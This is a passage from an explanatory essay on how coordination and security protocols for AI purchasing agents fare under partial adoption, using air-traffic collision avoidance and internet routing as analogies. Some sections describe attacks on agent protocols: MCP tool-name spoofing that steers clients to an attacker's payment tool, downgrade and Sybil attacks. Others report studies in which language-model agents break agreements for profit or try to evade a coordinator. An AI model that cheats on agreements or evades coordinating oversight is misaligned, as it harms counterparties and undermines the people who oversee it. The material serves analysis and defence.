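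Even Alice and Bob depend on how the owner has set up MPAC. In one mode, agents change the data first and notify the coordinator afterwards, so it may not discover a conflict until there is damage to undo. In the other, they must wait for approval before making a change. Qian and colleagues recommend waiting for approval when the agents belong to different organisations.

The MPAC evaluation did not include an agent like Carol. In the main benchmark, three agents that all used MPAC reviewed a set of code changes in 27 seconds, compared with 132 seconds when they worked one after another with a person mediating. This was a single run, and much of the gain came from letting the agents work at the same time. A comparison with agents working in parallel without MPAC would have shown more clearly what the protocol contributed.

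The team also ran 66 tests of rule-breaking. Agents tried to send messages without registering, appoint themselves arbiter, or get around a freeze by leaving out information, and the coordinator refused to let them. These tests all involved attempts to deceive or evade the coordinator, so they don't cover Carol's case, since she never contacts it. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that MPAC generally assumes participants will follow the protocol, and that they have not yet worked out a full model of hostile behaviour.

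### Designing for a partner that may not cooperate

A storage system can stop Carol because every change passes through it. Airspace and the open web have no such single point of control, so adopters there need rules that work even when the other party does nothing.

An agent needs a safe default for when no reply comes. MPAC's default is to stop, since leaving a file unchanged for an hour usually does little harm. An aircraft cannot stop, so TCAS tells the pilot to climb or descend without waiting for the other aircraft's agreement. The purchasing agent's default might be to make no payment, or to buy from a more expensive seller that always has stock. Waiting indefinitely would not be safe if the servers are needed urgently.

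The chosen action should also work if the other party does not change its plan. TCAS comes close to this. In the US model, when one pilot followed the advisory and the other ignored it, the risk fell by about 90 per cent. When both followed it, most of the remaining risk was removed too. By contrast, suppose two agents each plan to buy 18 of a seller's 24 servers and agree to cut their orders to 12. If only one agent cuts its order, there are only 12 servers left for the other's order of 18. An agent that buys from another seller instead avoids the clash whether or not the other agent keeps its promise.

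Even after an agreement, an agent should keep checking what the other side does. For example, a purchasing agent that has agreed to buy South's servers and leave North's to a competitor can check South's stock again just before it pays. If the competitor has bought South's servers anyway, the agent can switch to North.

But if both agents change their plans when they notice a problem, they may clash again. TCAS reduces this danger. When both aircraft have it, only the one with the lower transponder address can start a reversal, and the other then reverses to match. TCAS also allows only one such reversal per encounter. AI agents could use their identifiers in a similar way if both had adopted the same rule.

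The Überlingen collision also shows that an agent must know in advance whose instruction takes priority. A marketplace might tell the purchasing agent to give up its reservation while the agent's owner tells it to buy immediately. If the competitor has already acted on the marketplace's decision, following the owner could cause the clash that decision was meant to prevent. The owner should therefore be able to see the marketplace's decision before giving a conflicting order. The controller in Zurich lacked the equivalent information.

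### The cost of yielding too often

An agent that prepares for an uncooperative partner will often give way unnecessarily. In the US data used by Espindle and colleagues, two aircraft came close enough to roughly meet the conditions for an advisory about once every 61 flight hours. Without TCAS, only about three in 1,000 of these encounters would have become near-collisions. Most advisories therefore require pilots to respond when no near-collision would have occurred anyway.

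These unnecessary advisories can also undermine safety. EUROCONTROL warns that frequent false alerts may lead pilots to ignore even necessary advisories. ACAS Xa issued about 60 per cent fewer advisories than TCAS 7.1 while reducing the overall risk, so better predictions can reduce both. However, it gave no advisory in 15 per cent of very close encounters, compared with 3 per cent for TCAS. The aircraft in these encounters were approaching each other very slowly, and the simulations found no resulting loss of safety.

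Yielding can be the right decision even when it usually turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose the purchasing agent can avoid a possible clash by paying another seller $200 more, while a clash would cost $5,000. It should yield whenever the chance of a clash is above 4 per cent. At 10 per cent, nine out of ten concessions will be unnecessary, but 100 concessions will cost $20,000 and prevent an average of $50,000 in losses.

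However, only adopters bear this burden. Suppose an adopter always yields to an agent that does not reply, and yields half the time to another adopter. If agents meet at random and a share p of them are adopters, an adopter yields in a share 1 − p/2 of its conflicts. This is 85 per cent at 30 per cent adoption and 55 per cent at 90 per cent adoption. A non-adopter never has to yield to an adopter, whether it is unaware of the protocol or stays silent on purpose to exploit the rule.

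## New failures that a mixed population creates

The coverage formulas assume that encounters a protocol doesn't cover are no more dangerous than they would be without it, which was not true at Überlingen. The assumption also failed when researchers simulated partial adoption of a routing security protocol across the whole internet. Some networks ended up worse off than if no one had adopted it.

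### Ranking security against cost

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, run separately by internet providers, companies and universities. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which destinations it can reach and by what path. BGP does not check whether a path is real, so an attacker can announce a false one and then read or discard the traffic it attracts.

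Operators can add two checks. Origin validation confirms that the network at the end of a path has the right to use the addresses there. Path validation, whose main version is BGPsec, confirms every step, but only if every network on the path has adopted it.

Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, asked how much path validation would add to origin validation. On a 2012 map of 39,056 networks, they simulated an attacker that falsely claims a direct link to its victim. Origin validation misses this because the false path ends at the right network. Even so, on average at least 60 per cent of networks kept sending traffic to the real destination, because the false claim adds a step to the attacker's path and operators tend to favour short paths.

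Operators that adopt path validation must still accept insecure paths, or they would lose contact with everyone who has not adopted it. They therefore have to decide how to rank security against their other criteria for choosing a path. Operators usually choose by cost first, preferring to send traffic through a customer, who pays them, then a peer, who exchanges traffic for free, and last a provider, whom they pay. Among paths of equal cost, they take the shortest. They can rank security before cost, between cost and length, or after both.

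In a survey of 100 operators, 10 per cent said they would put security first and 41 per cent said third. The gains below are percentage-point increases in the share of networks that avoid the attack.

| Where operators rank security | Operators who would do so | Largest possible gain, whoever adopts | Gain for traffic to 17 large content providers when about half of networks adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
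| First | 10% | About 40 | At least 26 |
| Second, after cost | 20% | 29 | At least 9.4 |
| Third, after cost and length | 41% | 15 | At least 4 |

Under the most popular policy, even the best possible set of adopters could only raise the share of networks that avoid the attack from 60 to 75 per cent. Under a policy that puts security first, when half of all networks had adopted, about 97 per cent of networks still reached an adopter's addresses during an attack.

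Recruiting the biggest networks did not make up for a weak policy. When the 13 largest providers and all their customers at the edge of the internet adopted, a fifth of all networks had adopted. But if networks ranked security second or third when choosing routes, the gain for traffic to those adopters was less than 0.2 points. A few large AI services could likewise raise coverage quickly but add little protection if the agents that check signatures give those signatures little weight.

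### Downgrade attacks

In a downgrade attack, the attacker gets an adopter to abandon a secure option for an insecure one. One of the simulated victims, a web-hosting company, normally reaches the large provider Level 3 over a secure path that it pays for. The attacker claims a direct link to Level 3, and the claim reaches the company through a peer as an unsigned path of four steps. This path is free, so if the company ranks cost above security, its routers switch to it. Lychev and colleagues found that downgrade attacks eliminated most secure paths to the content providers when only the largest providers, the content providers and their edge customers had adopted.

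They also proved that a network that ranks security first keeps its secure path during an attack, as long as that path does not already run through the attacker. They suggest that operators unwilling to rank security first wait before dropping a secure path for one that looks better. Groups of adopters could also agree to put security first only for traffic among themselves.

A purchasing agent can make the same mistake as the web-hosting company. Suppose its usual seller offers servers for $800 each with a valid signature, and a fraudster offers the same model for $700 without one. An agent that compares prices first and uses signatures only to break ties will choose the fraudster. It has adopted the protocol and checked both offers correctly, but because the prices differ, the result of the check doesn't affect its decision.

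Current agent protocols allow such downgrades. Authentication is optional in A2A, according to *We Have All the Cards* (2026). *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) examines MCP, A2A and two more decentralised protocols, Agora and ANP. Proof of identity is optional in Agora, and ANP does not force agents to use the current version. The four protocols also make different assumptions about trust, so combining them creates further opportunities for downgrades. *AgentRFC* (Zheng, 2026) also identifies security gaps that appear only when protocols work together.

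This evidence shows that downgrades are possible, but not that they are common. Anbiaee and colleagues based their ratings on the protocols' specifications because they had few public deployments to study, and they did not measure how often agents fall back to an unauthenticated channel.

They ran one experiment, on MCP. A legitimate server and an attacker's server both offered a payment tool with the same name, and nothing in the protocol tied the tool to its provider. When the client used whichever server was listed first, it chose the attacker in either none or all of 100 trials, depending on the order. When the attacker copied the real tool's description and the client broke ties at random, it chose the attacker 52 times. Partial adoption leaves many such choices. In the routing study, even when networks ranked security first and half had adopted, the outcome for more than a tenth of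 networks depended on how they broke ties between insecure paths.

*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes a defence for MCP called pinning. Once a server has shown valid credentials, the client checks for them every time and warns the user if they are missing. This would expose a fraudster posing as the usual seller, but not one using a new name and offering a lower price.

### Harm to bystanders

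Adoption can also expose a non-adopter that was previously safe. In another of the simulated attacks, a Polish internet provider has two paths to the music service Pandora. The real one has three steps and the attacker's appears to have five, so the provider takes the real one. Then its supplier adopts path validation and switches to a secure but longer path, which lengthens the real path to six steps. The Polish provider cannot check either path, so it takes the five-step one and sends its traffic to the attacker.

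Other companies' adoption of a protocol could also harm a parts dealer who has never heard of coordination protocols. Suppose a wholesaler sells the dealer servers for $820 and a fraudster advertises them for $850. The wholesaler then adopts a rule to buy only from signed suppliers, and its price rises to $880. The dealer's agent cannot read signatures, and it now picks the fraudster because the advertised price is lower.

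Non-adopters can benefit too. In the same simulated attack, a non-adopting US defence network avoided the attacker because its supplier had adopted. Across all the simulations, such benefits were much more common than harm. Harm to bystanders is therefore a weak argument against adoption, but it can make a count of protected adopters overstate the net gain.

Operators face a trade-off between protecting adopters and avoiding harm to bystanders. Lychev and colleagues proved that if all adopters rank security third, further adoption can never expose a network that was safe before. Adopters then use a secure path only when it is as cheap and as short as the alternative, so they never pass a longer path on to their neighbours. But this policy also gives adopters the least protection. Ranking security first nearly eliminates downgrades but can harm bystanders, while ranking it second allows both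 downgrades and harm to bystanders.

Some designs for AI agents guarantee only that adopters will be no worse off. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) proposes giving tools from non-adopting vendors a cautious default level of trust, so that they cannot weaken the guarantees for everyone else. This protects the wholesaler in the example but not the dealer.

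### Adopters with conflicting policies

Adopters can also cause trouble for each other if they rank security differently. Suppose a Norwegian internet provider puts security first, and the Swedish provider that supplies it puts cost first. The Norwegian provider normally reaches a destination over a secure path through the Swedish one. When a link on that path fails, the Norwegian provider falls back on an insecure path of its own. The Swedish provider then uses that path too, because sending traffic through a customer earns it money.

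When the link is repaired, the Swedish provider keeps the more profitable path, so it has no secure path to offer. The Norwegian provider therefore has to keep using the insecure one. A brief fault has permanently changed where the traffic goes, though neither operator has made an error. Engineers find such cases hard to diagnose. In some of them, the routes can keep switching back and forth.

Lychev and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if all adopters give security the same rank. Routing then always settles into one stable state, whichever networks have adopted and even during the attack they studied. The theorem holds for all three rankings, so operators who cannot agree to put security first would still gain stability by agreeing to put it third. It assumes that operators otherwise choose paths by cost and length in the usual way.

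Companies that run AI agents have not agreed on a ranking. *Breaking the Protocol* would let each MCP client accept unsigned servers with a warning (the default during the transition), ask the user, or reject them. Google and Loosemore also give websites conflicting advice on how heavily to weigh signatures.

Supply chains of agents could get stuck the same way the two internet providers did. Suppose a dealer's agent prefers signed stock and a broker's agent looks for the lowest price. The dealer buys a manufacturer's signed servers through the broker. During an outage at the manufacturer, the dealer turns to an unsigned importer, and the broker finds it cheaper to buy from the dealer. After the outage, the broker has no reason to return to the manufacturer, so the dealer can no longer get signed servers through the broker. This example is an analogy, not an observed failure. The routing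 theorem does not automatically apply to markets, where prices and stock change as agents trade.

### Routing security in 2026

Operators have never tested these predictions on a live network, because they have hardly deployed BGPsec. According to SIDN's *Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly*, BGPsec needs more processing power than existing routers have, so deployment must wait for a new generation of routers.

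Origin validation has spread much further. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 60.3 per cent of routes worldwide had a valid origin record early in the year, 37.7 per cent had none, and 2 per cent conflicted with one. The valid share had risen about six points in a year. All the backbone providers now check these records, so they block many false announcements before smaller networks receive them.

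A lighter form of path checking, called ASPA, is just starting to be used. A network publishes a list of its providers, and others use the list to spot impossible paths without routers having to sign anything. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found that the number of networks publishing such lists rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, still only about 0.5 per cent of networks. The gap that Lychev and colleagues studied therefore remains open. Mattke's *ARIN at CHI-NOG 13* (2026) recounts that a trainer at a 2026 workshop, asked by an audience member, said nothing stops an attacker from posing as the legitimate origin.

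### Exploiting predictable adopters

Downgrades and false paths exploit how adopters treat insecure options. An agent can also exploit how adopters treat other agents, particularly if adopters always yield to an agent that stays silent.

Suppose two purchasing agents are choosing between two sellers, North and South. As in the earlier example, an agent gains 10 if it alone goes to North, 6 if it alone goes to South, and 2 if both go to the same seller. When two adopters meet, they toss a coin to decide which of them goes to North, and each gains 8 on average. When an adopter meets a silent agent, the adopter goes to South and gains 6, while the silent agent goes to North and gains 10. Two silent agents both go to North and gain 2 each.

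If agents meet at random and a share p of them are adopters, an adopter gains 6 + 2p on average and a silent agent gains 2 + 8p. Adopters do better at 30 per cent adoption, with 6.6 against 4.4, but silent agents do better at 90 per cent, with 9.2 against 7.8. Above two-thirds adoption, agents gain more by exploiting adopters than by adopting the protocol themselves, which gives some of them a reason to free ride.

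Adopters could remove this advantage by yielding less predictably. If they went to North anyway in a quarter of their meetings with silent agents, a silent agent would gain 8 on average from meeting an adopter, no more than adopters gain from each other. But the adopter's own average gain from meeting a silent agent would fall from 6 to 5, and honest agents that lack the protocol would suffer too. Adopters cannot use this approach where a clash could kill people, as between aircraft.

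Agents that keep their agreements are exposed in a similar way. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had language-model agents negotiate a catering contract and carry it out over several weeks of simulated payments and deliveries. Depending on the set-up, the agents broke their agreements with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of runs, often for extra profit when the contract was easy to fulfil. Instructions or incentives not to cheat cut this to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but the agents also earned much less. An owner who puts profit first would therefore have a reason to leave such instructions out.

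Sajja and Zimmermann describe a safer strategy of keeping the agreement until the other side visibly breaks it, then acting in self-defence. Language models can learn to behave like this. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a small model on repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model cooperated with copies of itself and with agents that always cooperated, but not with agents that never did. The strategy limits losses to the first betrayal in a series, so it offers little protection in a single large purchase.

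Trust can also spread errors through a group. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single persuasive adversary joined a debate among agents. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30 per cent of the agents moved towards a false answer.

### False identities

An agent that punishes cheats has to recognise them when they come back. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many, so it can cheat under one name and return under another. It can also use several names at once. If a marketplace divides 24 servers equally between two buyers, each gets 12, but a buyer that registers under three names gets 18. A seller can also create three false customers to praise a fourth identity and give it a good reputation.

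Web Bot Auth signatures do not prevent this, because one owner can sign from many web addresses.

Registration counts can be misleading, as they were on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In early 2026 it advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz accessed its exposed database and found only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site did not limit the rate of registrations, so anyone could create millions of agents with a short program. The site also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person.

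Whatever the explanation for these figures, the number of registered agents was a poor guide to how many independent parties were taking part. Reid and colleagues treat the figures as some evidence of fabricated identities, while Wiz attributes the ratio to how new such sites are. The figures do not prove a Sybil attack, since one person can have good reasons to run many agents.

False identities can distort any adoption rate counted by agent. Suppose a market has 1,000 agents with separate owners, and 300 of them follow a protocol that works only when both sides use it. Adoption is 30 per cent, so the protocol covers 9 per cent of random encounters. One of the adopters then registers 1,000 extra identities that all follow the protocol. Adoption appears to be 65 per cent, which implies coverage of 42 per cent, but encounters between the original agents are no safer than before. If the extra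 identities did not follow the protocol, adoption would appear to fall to 15 per cent. Counting by traffic does not fully solve the problem, because false agents can trade with each other.

Counting by owner would be better, but someone has to verify the owners. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each person to one root credential and linking every agent to the person or organisation behind it. The usual evidence, such as identity documents, phone numbers and payment cards, is hard to collect at scale, and people who value their privacy may refuse to give it. A registration fee is simpler. At $100 each, the 1,000 extra identities would cost $100,000, although an attacker might still pay for a large enough prize.

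### Relying on a display that shows only adopters

Even an accurate count of adopters can give false confidence. Lychev and colleagues warn that the number of secure paths in normal conditions is a "poor proxy" for security. Attackers can make many of those paths disappear, and many of the rest belong to networks that would have avoided the attack anyway.

People can make a similar mistake with a display. A screen that relies only on ADS-B In shows the aircraft that broadcast their positions and omits the rest, so aircraft may be nearby even when the screen is empty. A company's dashboard of announced purchases has the same limitation. If it shows no competing orders for North's servers, there may be none, or the competing agents may not use the protocol.

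People may stop looking for clashes that the dashboard doesn't show. In an invented example, a manager who checks orders by hand catches half of all clashes. With the dashboard, the manager catches 95 per cent of clashes with adopters, but checks less carefully and catches only 10 per cent of the others. At 30 per cent adoption, the manager catches about 36 per cent of all clashes, fewer than by hand. The dashboard improves on manual checks only when adoption exceeds 47 per cent. In general, the break-even point depends on how much less carefully people check as well as on how well the protocol works.

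A better dashboard would also show how many purchases go unannounced. If North's stock has fallen by 24 servers in the past hour and agents announced purchases of only nine, the manager can see that buyers outside the protocol took the other 15.

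## Why adoption stalls or spreads

How much a company gains from installing a protocol depends on how many others have already installed it, which is called a network effect. A two-sided protocol becomes more useful with each new adopter, so it offers the least to the first ones and may never get started. A one-sided protocol starts easily but then stalls, because each adopter gives other companies some protection for free and leaves them with less to gain from adopting it themselves.

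The two models in this section are illustrations with invented numbers. In both, each company runs one agent, all agents are equally busy, and agents meet at random, so the adoption rate p is the same whether it is measured by agents or by traffic.

### Critical mass

Suppose a two-sided protocol costs a company c a month. The company gets a stand-alone benefit s even if nobody else adopts, perhaps because it has better records of its own agent's plans. It also gets a network benefit that rises in proportion to p, the share of participants that have adopted, and reaches b when everyone has. Its net gain from adopting is s + bp − c.

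If c is 10, s is 2 and b is 20, the first adopter loses 8 a month, but at full adoption every company gains 12. Companies break even when the adoption rate, p, is (c − s)/b, or 40 per cent. Below this critical mass, adopters lose money and drop out until none are left, while above it the remaining companies gain by joining, until all have joined. Zero and full adoption are both stable, since neither changes if a few companies join or leave.

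A temporary subsidy can permanently raise adoption, but only if it lasts long enough. A subsidy of 4 a month lowers the critical mass from 40 to 20 per cent. The sponsor can stop paying once adoption passes 40 per cent, because adopters then gain without help. If the sponsor stops at 30 per cent, adoption falls back to zero.

The subsidy alone would not start the process, because the first adopter would still lose 4. The sponsor could instead promise to cover any adopter's losses and add a little extra. If companies believe the promise, they all adopt, nobody makes a loss, and the sponsor pays almost nothing. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, describes a similar idea from the economist Glen Weyl, in which a seller ties its price to the number of users. But Schmalensee also points out that nobody knows in advance what users will pay for a very new product, so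 investors are reluctant to spend much on coordinating them.

The theory began with research on telephone services. Rohlfs (1974) showed in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service* that a service that gains value as people join typically has several possible equilibria at the same price. Which one it reaches depends partly on who subscribes at the start. Rohlfs worked at Bell Laboratories, and the paper's main example was a video calling service.

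Users in that model value the service differently, so growth can stop before everyone has joined. In one example, the maximum amounts people would pay if everyone subscribed are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each person's amount falls in proportion to the share of people who subscribe. At a price of 0.16, the critical mass is 20 per cent, and growth stops at 80 per cent because the remaining fifth don't find the service worth the price at that size. At any price above 0.25, the service always shrinks to nothing, even though almost three-quarters of people would pay a price just above 0.25 if everyone else subscribed.

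Rohlfs considered two ways to start such a service. The seller can give it free to a carefully chosen group for a limited time, or charge a low price at first and raise it as more people join. Either might work, but Rohlfs warned that reaching the best outcome could involve "ruinous (albeit temporary) promotional costs".

The choice of group matters because people mostly want to reach particular others. Schmalensee gives the example of two pairs of people, where each person cares only about calling the other member of their pair. Either pair can keep the service going without the other.

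Companies that trade mainly with each other can do the same. In the coverage formulas, r is the fraction of encounters that agents have with their own type, adopter or non-adopter. If r is 0.25 in the example above, critical mass falls from 40 to 20 per cent. If r is 0.4 or more, there is no critical mass, and even a small group gains by adopting together. An industry association might therefore do better to recruit one tight supply chain than the same number of scattered companies.

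### When companies differ

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that a single participant can determine whether a behavior spreads through a group. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter.

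Suppose each of 100 companies will adopt a protocol once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99. The company with a threshold of 0 adopts first, which leads the company with a threshold of 1 to adopt, and so on until all 100 have adopted. In a second group, identical except that the company with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, adoption stops after the first company. The average threshold is 49.5 in the first group and 49.51 in the second, so a survey of attitudes would find no difference between them. Low adoption is therefore poor evidence that companies dislike a protocol. In the second group, a sponsor could bring in all the others by paying one of the two companies with a threshold of 2 to adopt.

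Adoption generally stops spreading once every company whose threshold is met by the current adoption rate has adopted. A sponsor would need to know where the gaps between thresholds are, but companies hoping for the subsidy have little reason to reveal their thresholds.

### Waiting for others to move

Companies also act on what they expect others to do. In the model in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985), buyers must guess how large each product's network will be before they buy. The same costs and preferences can lead to several outcomes, each of which confirms the expectations that produced it. For example, if buyers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate as a result.

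In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that such expectations cannot trap an industry in an inferior standard if firms have identical preferences and complete information. With incomplete information, firms may stay with the old standard even though they would be better off switching, which is known as excess inertia.

Suppose two companies would each gain 12 a month if both adopted a protocol, while a company that adopted alone would lose 8. If the first company knows the second company's costs and benefits, it can adopt safely, because the second will then gain by following. But if it thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that the second will follow, it expects to lose 2 a month on average, so it waits. The second may be waiting for the same reason. Each needs to think the other is at least 40 per cent likely to follow before it adopts.

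The two companies could talk to each other, and Farrell and Saloner also considered how far that solves the problem. It should work well in this example, because a company that says it will follow has no reason to lie. It would work less well if there were thousands of companies, or if they wanted different standards.

Expectations matter most when a decision is hard to reverse. Schmalensee notes that Rohlfs's telephone subscribers could leave at little cost, so they did not need to predict the future. Later work, including a 1986 paper by Katz and Shapiro on technology adoption, dealt with longer commitments, such as buying one type of video recorder. Adopting agent protocols can involve either kind of decision. An operator can switch request signing on and off, but a company that rebuilds its purchasing system around one protocol will find it expensive to change. Excess inertia is more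 likely in the second case.

Signing has a different difficulty, because operators sign and websites check the signatures. Suppose signing costs an operator 2 a month and would be worth 10 if every site checked, while checking costs a site 1 a month and would be worth 10 if every agent signed. If benefits rise in proportion to adoption, signing pays only if more than 20 per cent of sites check, and checking pays only if more than 10 per cent of agents sign. When nobody does either, no operator or site has a reason to start. An intermediary such as Cloudflare can break the deadlock by raising the share of sites that check to, say, 50 per cent, at which point signing pays even for the first operator.

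### Rival standards and converters

Rival standards can leave everyone below critical mass. In the two-sided example, suppose 30 per cent of companies use one standard and another 30 per cent use an incompatible one. Each adopter can coordinate with only 30 per cent of companies and loses 2 a month, so both standards decline. If the standards were compatible, each adopter could coordinate with 60 per cent of companies and gain 4 a month.

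The owner of the larger standard may still resist compatibility. Suppose one standard has 50 per cent of companies and its rival has 20 per cent. Users of the larger standard gain 2 a month, so it can survive alone, but users of the smaller one lose 4. Compatibility would give both groups a gain of 6 a month, but the larger standard's owner would lose its advantage over the rival.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms with large networks or good reputations tended to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society. Firms with small networks tended to favour it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off. The firms' combined incentive to make their products compatible was weaker than the benefit to society would justify.

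A new standard also has to draw users away from an old one. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, pointed out that when a transition is gradual, the first to switch suffer disproportionately from incompatibility, which can make an industry too slow to switch (excess inertia). But those who stay behind are stranded if the others switch, which can make an industry switch too readily (excess momentum).

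They also found that a temporary price cut can permanently keep a competitor out. The owner of a weak agent protocol could therefore use the same tactic as the sponsor of a strong one, making its protocol free until adoption passed critical mass. A safer protocol would then struggle to attract its first users.

Converters can connect rival standards without merging them. Berg (1988), writing about telecommunications, describes such "gateway technologies" as an alternative to standardisation. In the example with 30 per cent of companies on each standard, suppose a free converter preserves half the benefit of coordinating across the two. Each adopter would then gain 1 a month instead of losing 2, so both standards would grow. But the converter would also halve what adopters gain from a full merger, from 6 to 3, so they might try less hard to arrange one.

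Converters are less useful for security. A converter can translate an announcement that an agent will buy twelve servers, but it cannot create a valid signature for an agent that did not sign. If it signs the translated message with its own key, the recipient has to trust the converter. Similarly, Gill, Schapira and Goldberg (2011), in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, do not expect converters to help path validation spread in internet routing, because it works only if every network on a path has adopted it.

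### When others' precautions make yours worthwhile

Critical mass can also arise when companies protect themselves separately but remain exposed to each other's failures. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) describes airlines deciding whether to screen baggage for bombs. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still receive a dangerous bag from another airline, because in the paper's model it has no time to check transferred bags.

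Suppose a bomb would cost an airline 1,000, and screening costs 185. If the airline does not screen, it has a 20 per cent chance of loading a bomb itself. If the other airline does not screen, the first also has a 10 per cent chance of receiving one by transfer.

Screening costs each airline 185. If the other airline screens, screening saves 20 per cent of 1,000, or 200, so it is worth the cost. If the other airline does not, screening saves only 180, because in a tenth of the cases where it stops a bomb, a transferred bag would destroy the aircraft anyway. Each airline will therefore screen only if the other does. It is stable for both to screen or for neither to, but each airline expects to lose 280 if neither screens, compared with the 185 it pays if both do.

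This happens only when the cost is between 180 and 200. Each airline would screen whatever the other did if the cost were below 180, and neither would screen if it were above 200. With ten airlines, the lower limit is still about 181, because a bomb can destroy only one aircraft.

A computer virus is different because it can copy itself to every machine on a network. Kunreuther and Heal show that the value of protecting one computer approaches zero as the number of unprotected computers grows. With the same probabilities and losses as in the airline example, protecting one computer is worth 180 if one other computer is unprotected, about 77 if nine others are, and about 1 if 49 others are. A shared workspace would be more like the computer network than the airlines if one compromised agent could pass harmful instructions to all the others.

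A temporary push can be enough here too. Once every airline screens its baggage, none has an incentive to stop, according to *At Risk*, Wharton Magazine's account of this research. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, looked for the smallest group whose adoption would lead everyone else to follow. They proved that the smallest such group is also the cheapest to recruit, so a sponsor cannot save money by choosing a larger one.

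### Free riding on a one-sided protocol

In the same 2003 paper, Kunreuther and Heal contrast airlines with vaccination. A person has a strong reason to get vaccinated if nobody else has, but no reason if everyone else has had a fully effective vaccine and people can catch the disease only from each other. So even among identical people, some will choose to get vaccinated and others will not.

A one-sided protocol creates the same incentives. Suppose each agent has one encounter a month, and each party loses L on average when an encounter is unprotected. A company that adopts gives up c and has no unprotected encounters. A company that does not adopt has an unprotected encounter only when it meets another non-adopter, which happens with probability 1 − p. The net gain from adopting is therefore L(1 − p) − c.

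If L is 10 and c is 3, the first adopter gains 7. The gain shrinks as others adopt and reaches zero when p, the share of participants that have adopted, is 1 − c/L, or 70 per cent. Adoption stops there, and the other 30 per cent free ride on the protection that adopters provide.

| Adoption rate by agent (p) | Net gain from adopting the two-sided protocol | Net gain from adopting the one-sided protocol |
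|---|---|---|
| 0% | −8 | 7 |
| 20% | −4 | 5 |
| 40% | 0 | 3 |
| 70% | 6 | 0 |
| 85% | 9 | −1.5 |
| 100% | 12 | −3 |

The average cost per company, including losses and the protocol, is L(1 − p)² + cp. This is lowest when p is 1 − c/2L, or 85 per cent, so that is the best adoption rate for the companies as a group. Adoption stops below this rate because each company considers only its own savings and not the protection it would give the non-adopters it meets.

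In this example, free riding does little damage. The average cost is 3.00 at 70 per cent adoption and 2.78 at 85 per cent. It rises back to 3.00 at full adoption because the last companies to adopt each pay 3 a month to protect very few additional encounters.

The damage is much greater if people outside the market are harmed too. Suppose each unprotected encounter also costs them 40. The best adoption rate is then 95 per cent, but the companies still stop at 70 per cent because they do not bear the extra cost. The total cost per company, including harm to outsiders, is 4.80 at 70 per cent and 2.93 at 95 per cent.

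A temporary subsidy would not solve this. A subsidy of 1.5 a month would raise adoption from 70 to 85 per cent, but at 85 per cent the protocol saves an adopter only 1.5 a month and costs 3. If the subsidy ended, companies would drop out until adoption returned to 70 per cent. The subsidy therefore has to last as long as the protocol is needed, whereas a two-sided protocol needs one only until it passes critical mass.

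If most of a protocol's cost is installation, companies that have already paid for it have no reason to remove it when a subsidy ends. Adoption would then fall only gradually, as companies replaced their systems and new companies entered the market without it.

The motive to adopt can weaken sharply as others adopt, as it does with TCAS. In US figures from Espindle and colleagues, fitting TCAS to one of two aircraft with suitable transponders removes about 88 per cent of the collision risk, but fitting it to the second removes only another 11 per cent. An airline that thought only about safety would have much less reason to buy TCAS if every aircraft it met already had it.

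### Using competition to spread secure routing

Gill and colleagues tested whether a few early adopters of path validation could lead to its adoption across the internet. Security alone gives the first adopters little reason to pay for path validation, so the researchers' plan relies on internet providers wanting to carry more paid traffic.

Under the plan, adopters choose the secure path whenever two paths are otherwise equally good, so a provider that adopts can win traffic from a competitor that has not. Providers also install a simpler version for their customers at the edge of the internet, such as banks and universities. With this version, customers sign their own routes but do not check anyone else's. These edge networks make up about 85 per cent of all networks.

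The team simulated this on a 2010 map of about 36,000 networks. In each round, a provider adopted if it expected its business from customer traffic to rise by more than a set amount representing the cost of adopting. The simulation began with five large content companies and five of the biggest internet providers as early adopters.

When networks adopted only if they would gain more than 5 per cent, those ten led 85 per cent of networks to adopt, and 65 per cent of paths became secure. The p² formula for a two-sided protocol would put the share of secure paths at 72 per cent.

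Competition drove the cascade. In one case, two providers offered Sprint, an early adopter, equally good paths to the same customer. The provider that was not getting the traffic had a reason to adopt in the first round to win it. By the fourth round, its rival had lost 3 per cent of its business to competitors and adopted to win the traffic back. The rival's business then rose to more than 125 per cent of its original level, but the gain had disappeared by about the fifteenth round because so many other providers had adopted.

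By the end, only 8 per cent of providers had gained more than 5 per cent, but those that never adopted had lost 13 per cent on average. Most providers therefore adopted to avoid falling behind and ended roughly where they had started. A fifth of providers never adopted, because they faced no competition for their customers.

When costs were high enough that providers required a gain of more than 50 per cent, even 200 well-connected early adopters brought in only 53 per cent of networks. Of the networks that became secure, 96 per cent were edge networks whose providers had installed the simple version for them, and competition accounted for the other 4 per cent. At costs above about 10 per cent, the choice of early adopters also mattered, and the five best-connected providers led to more adoption than 200 networks chosen at random.

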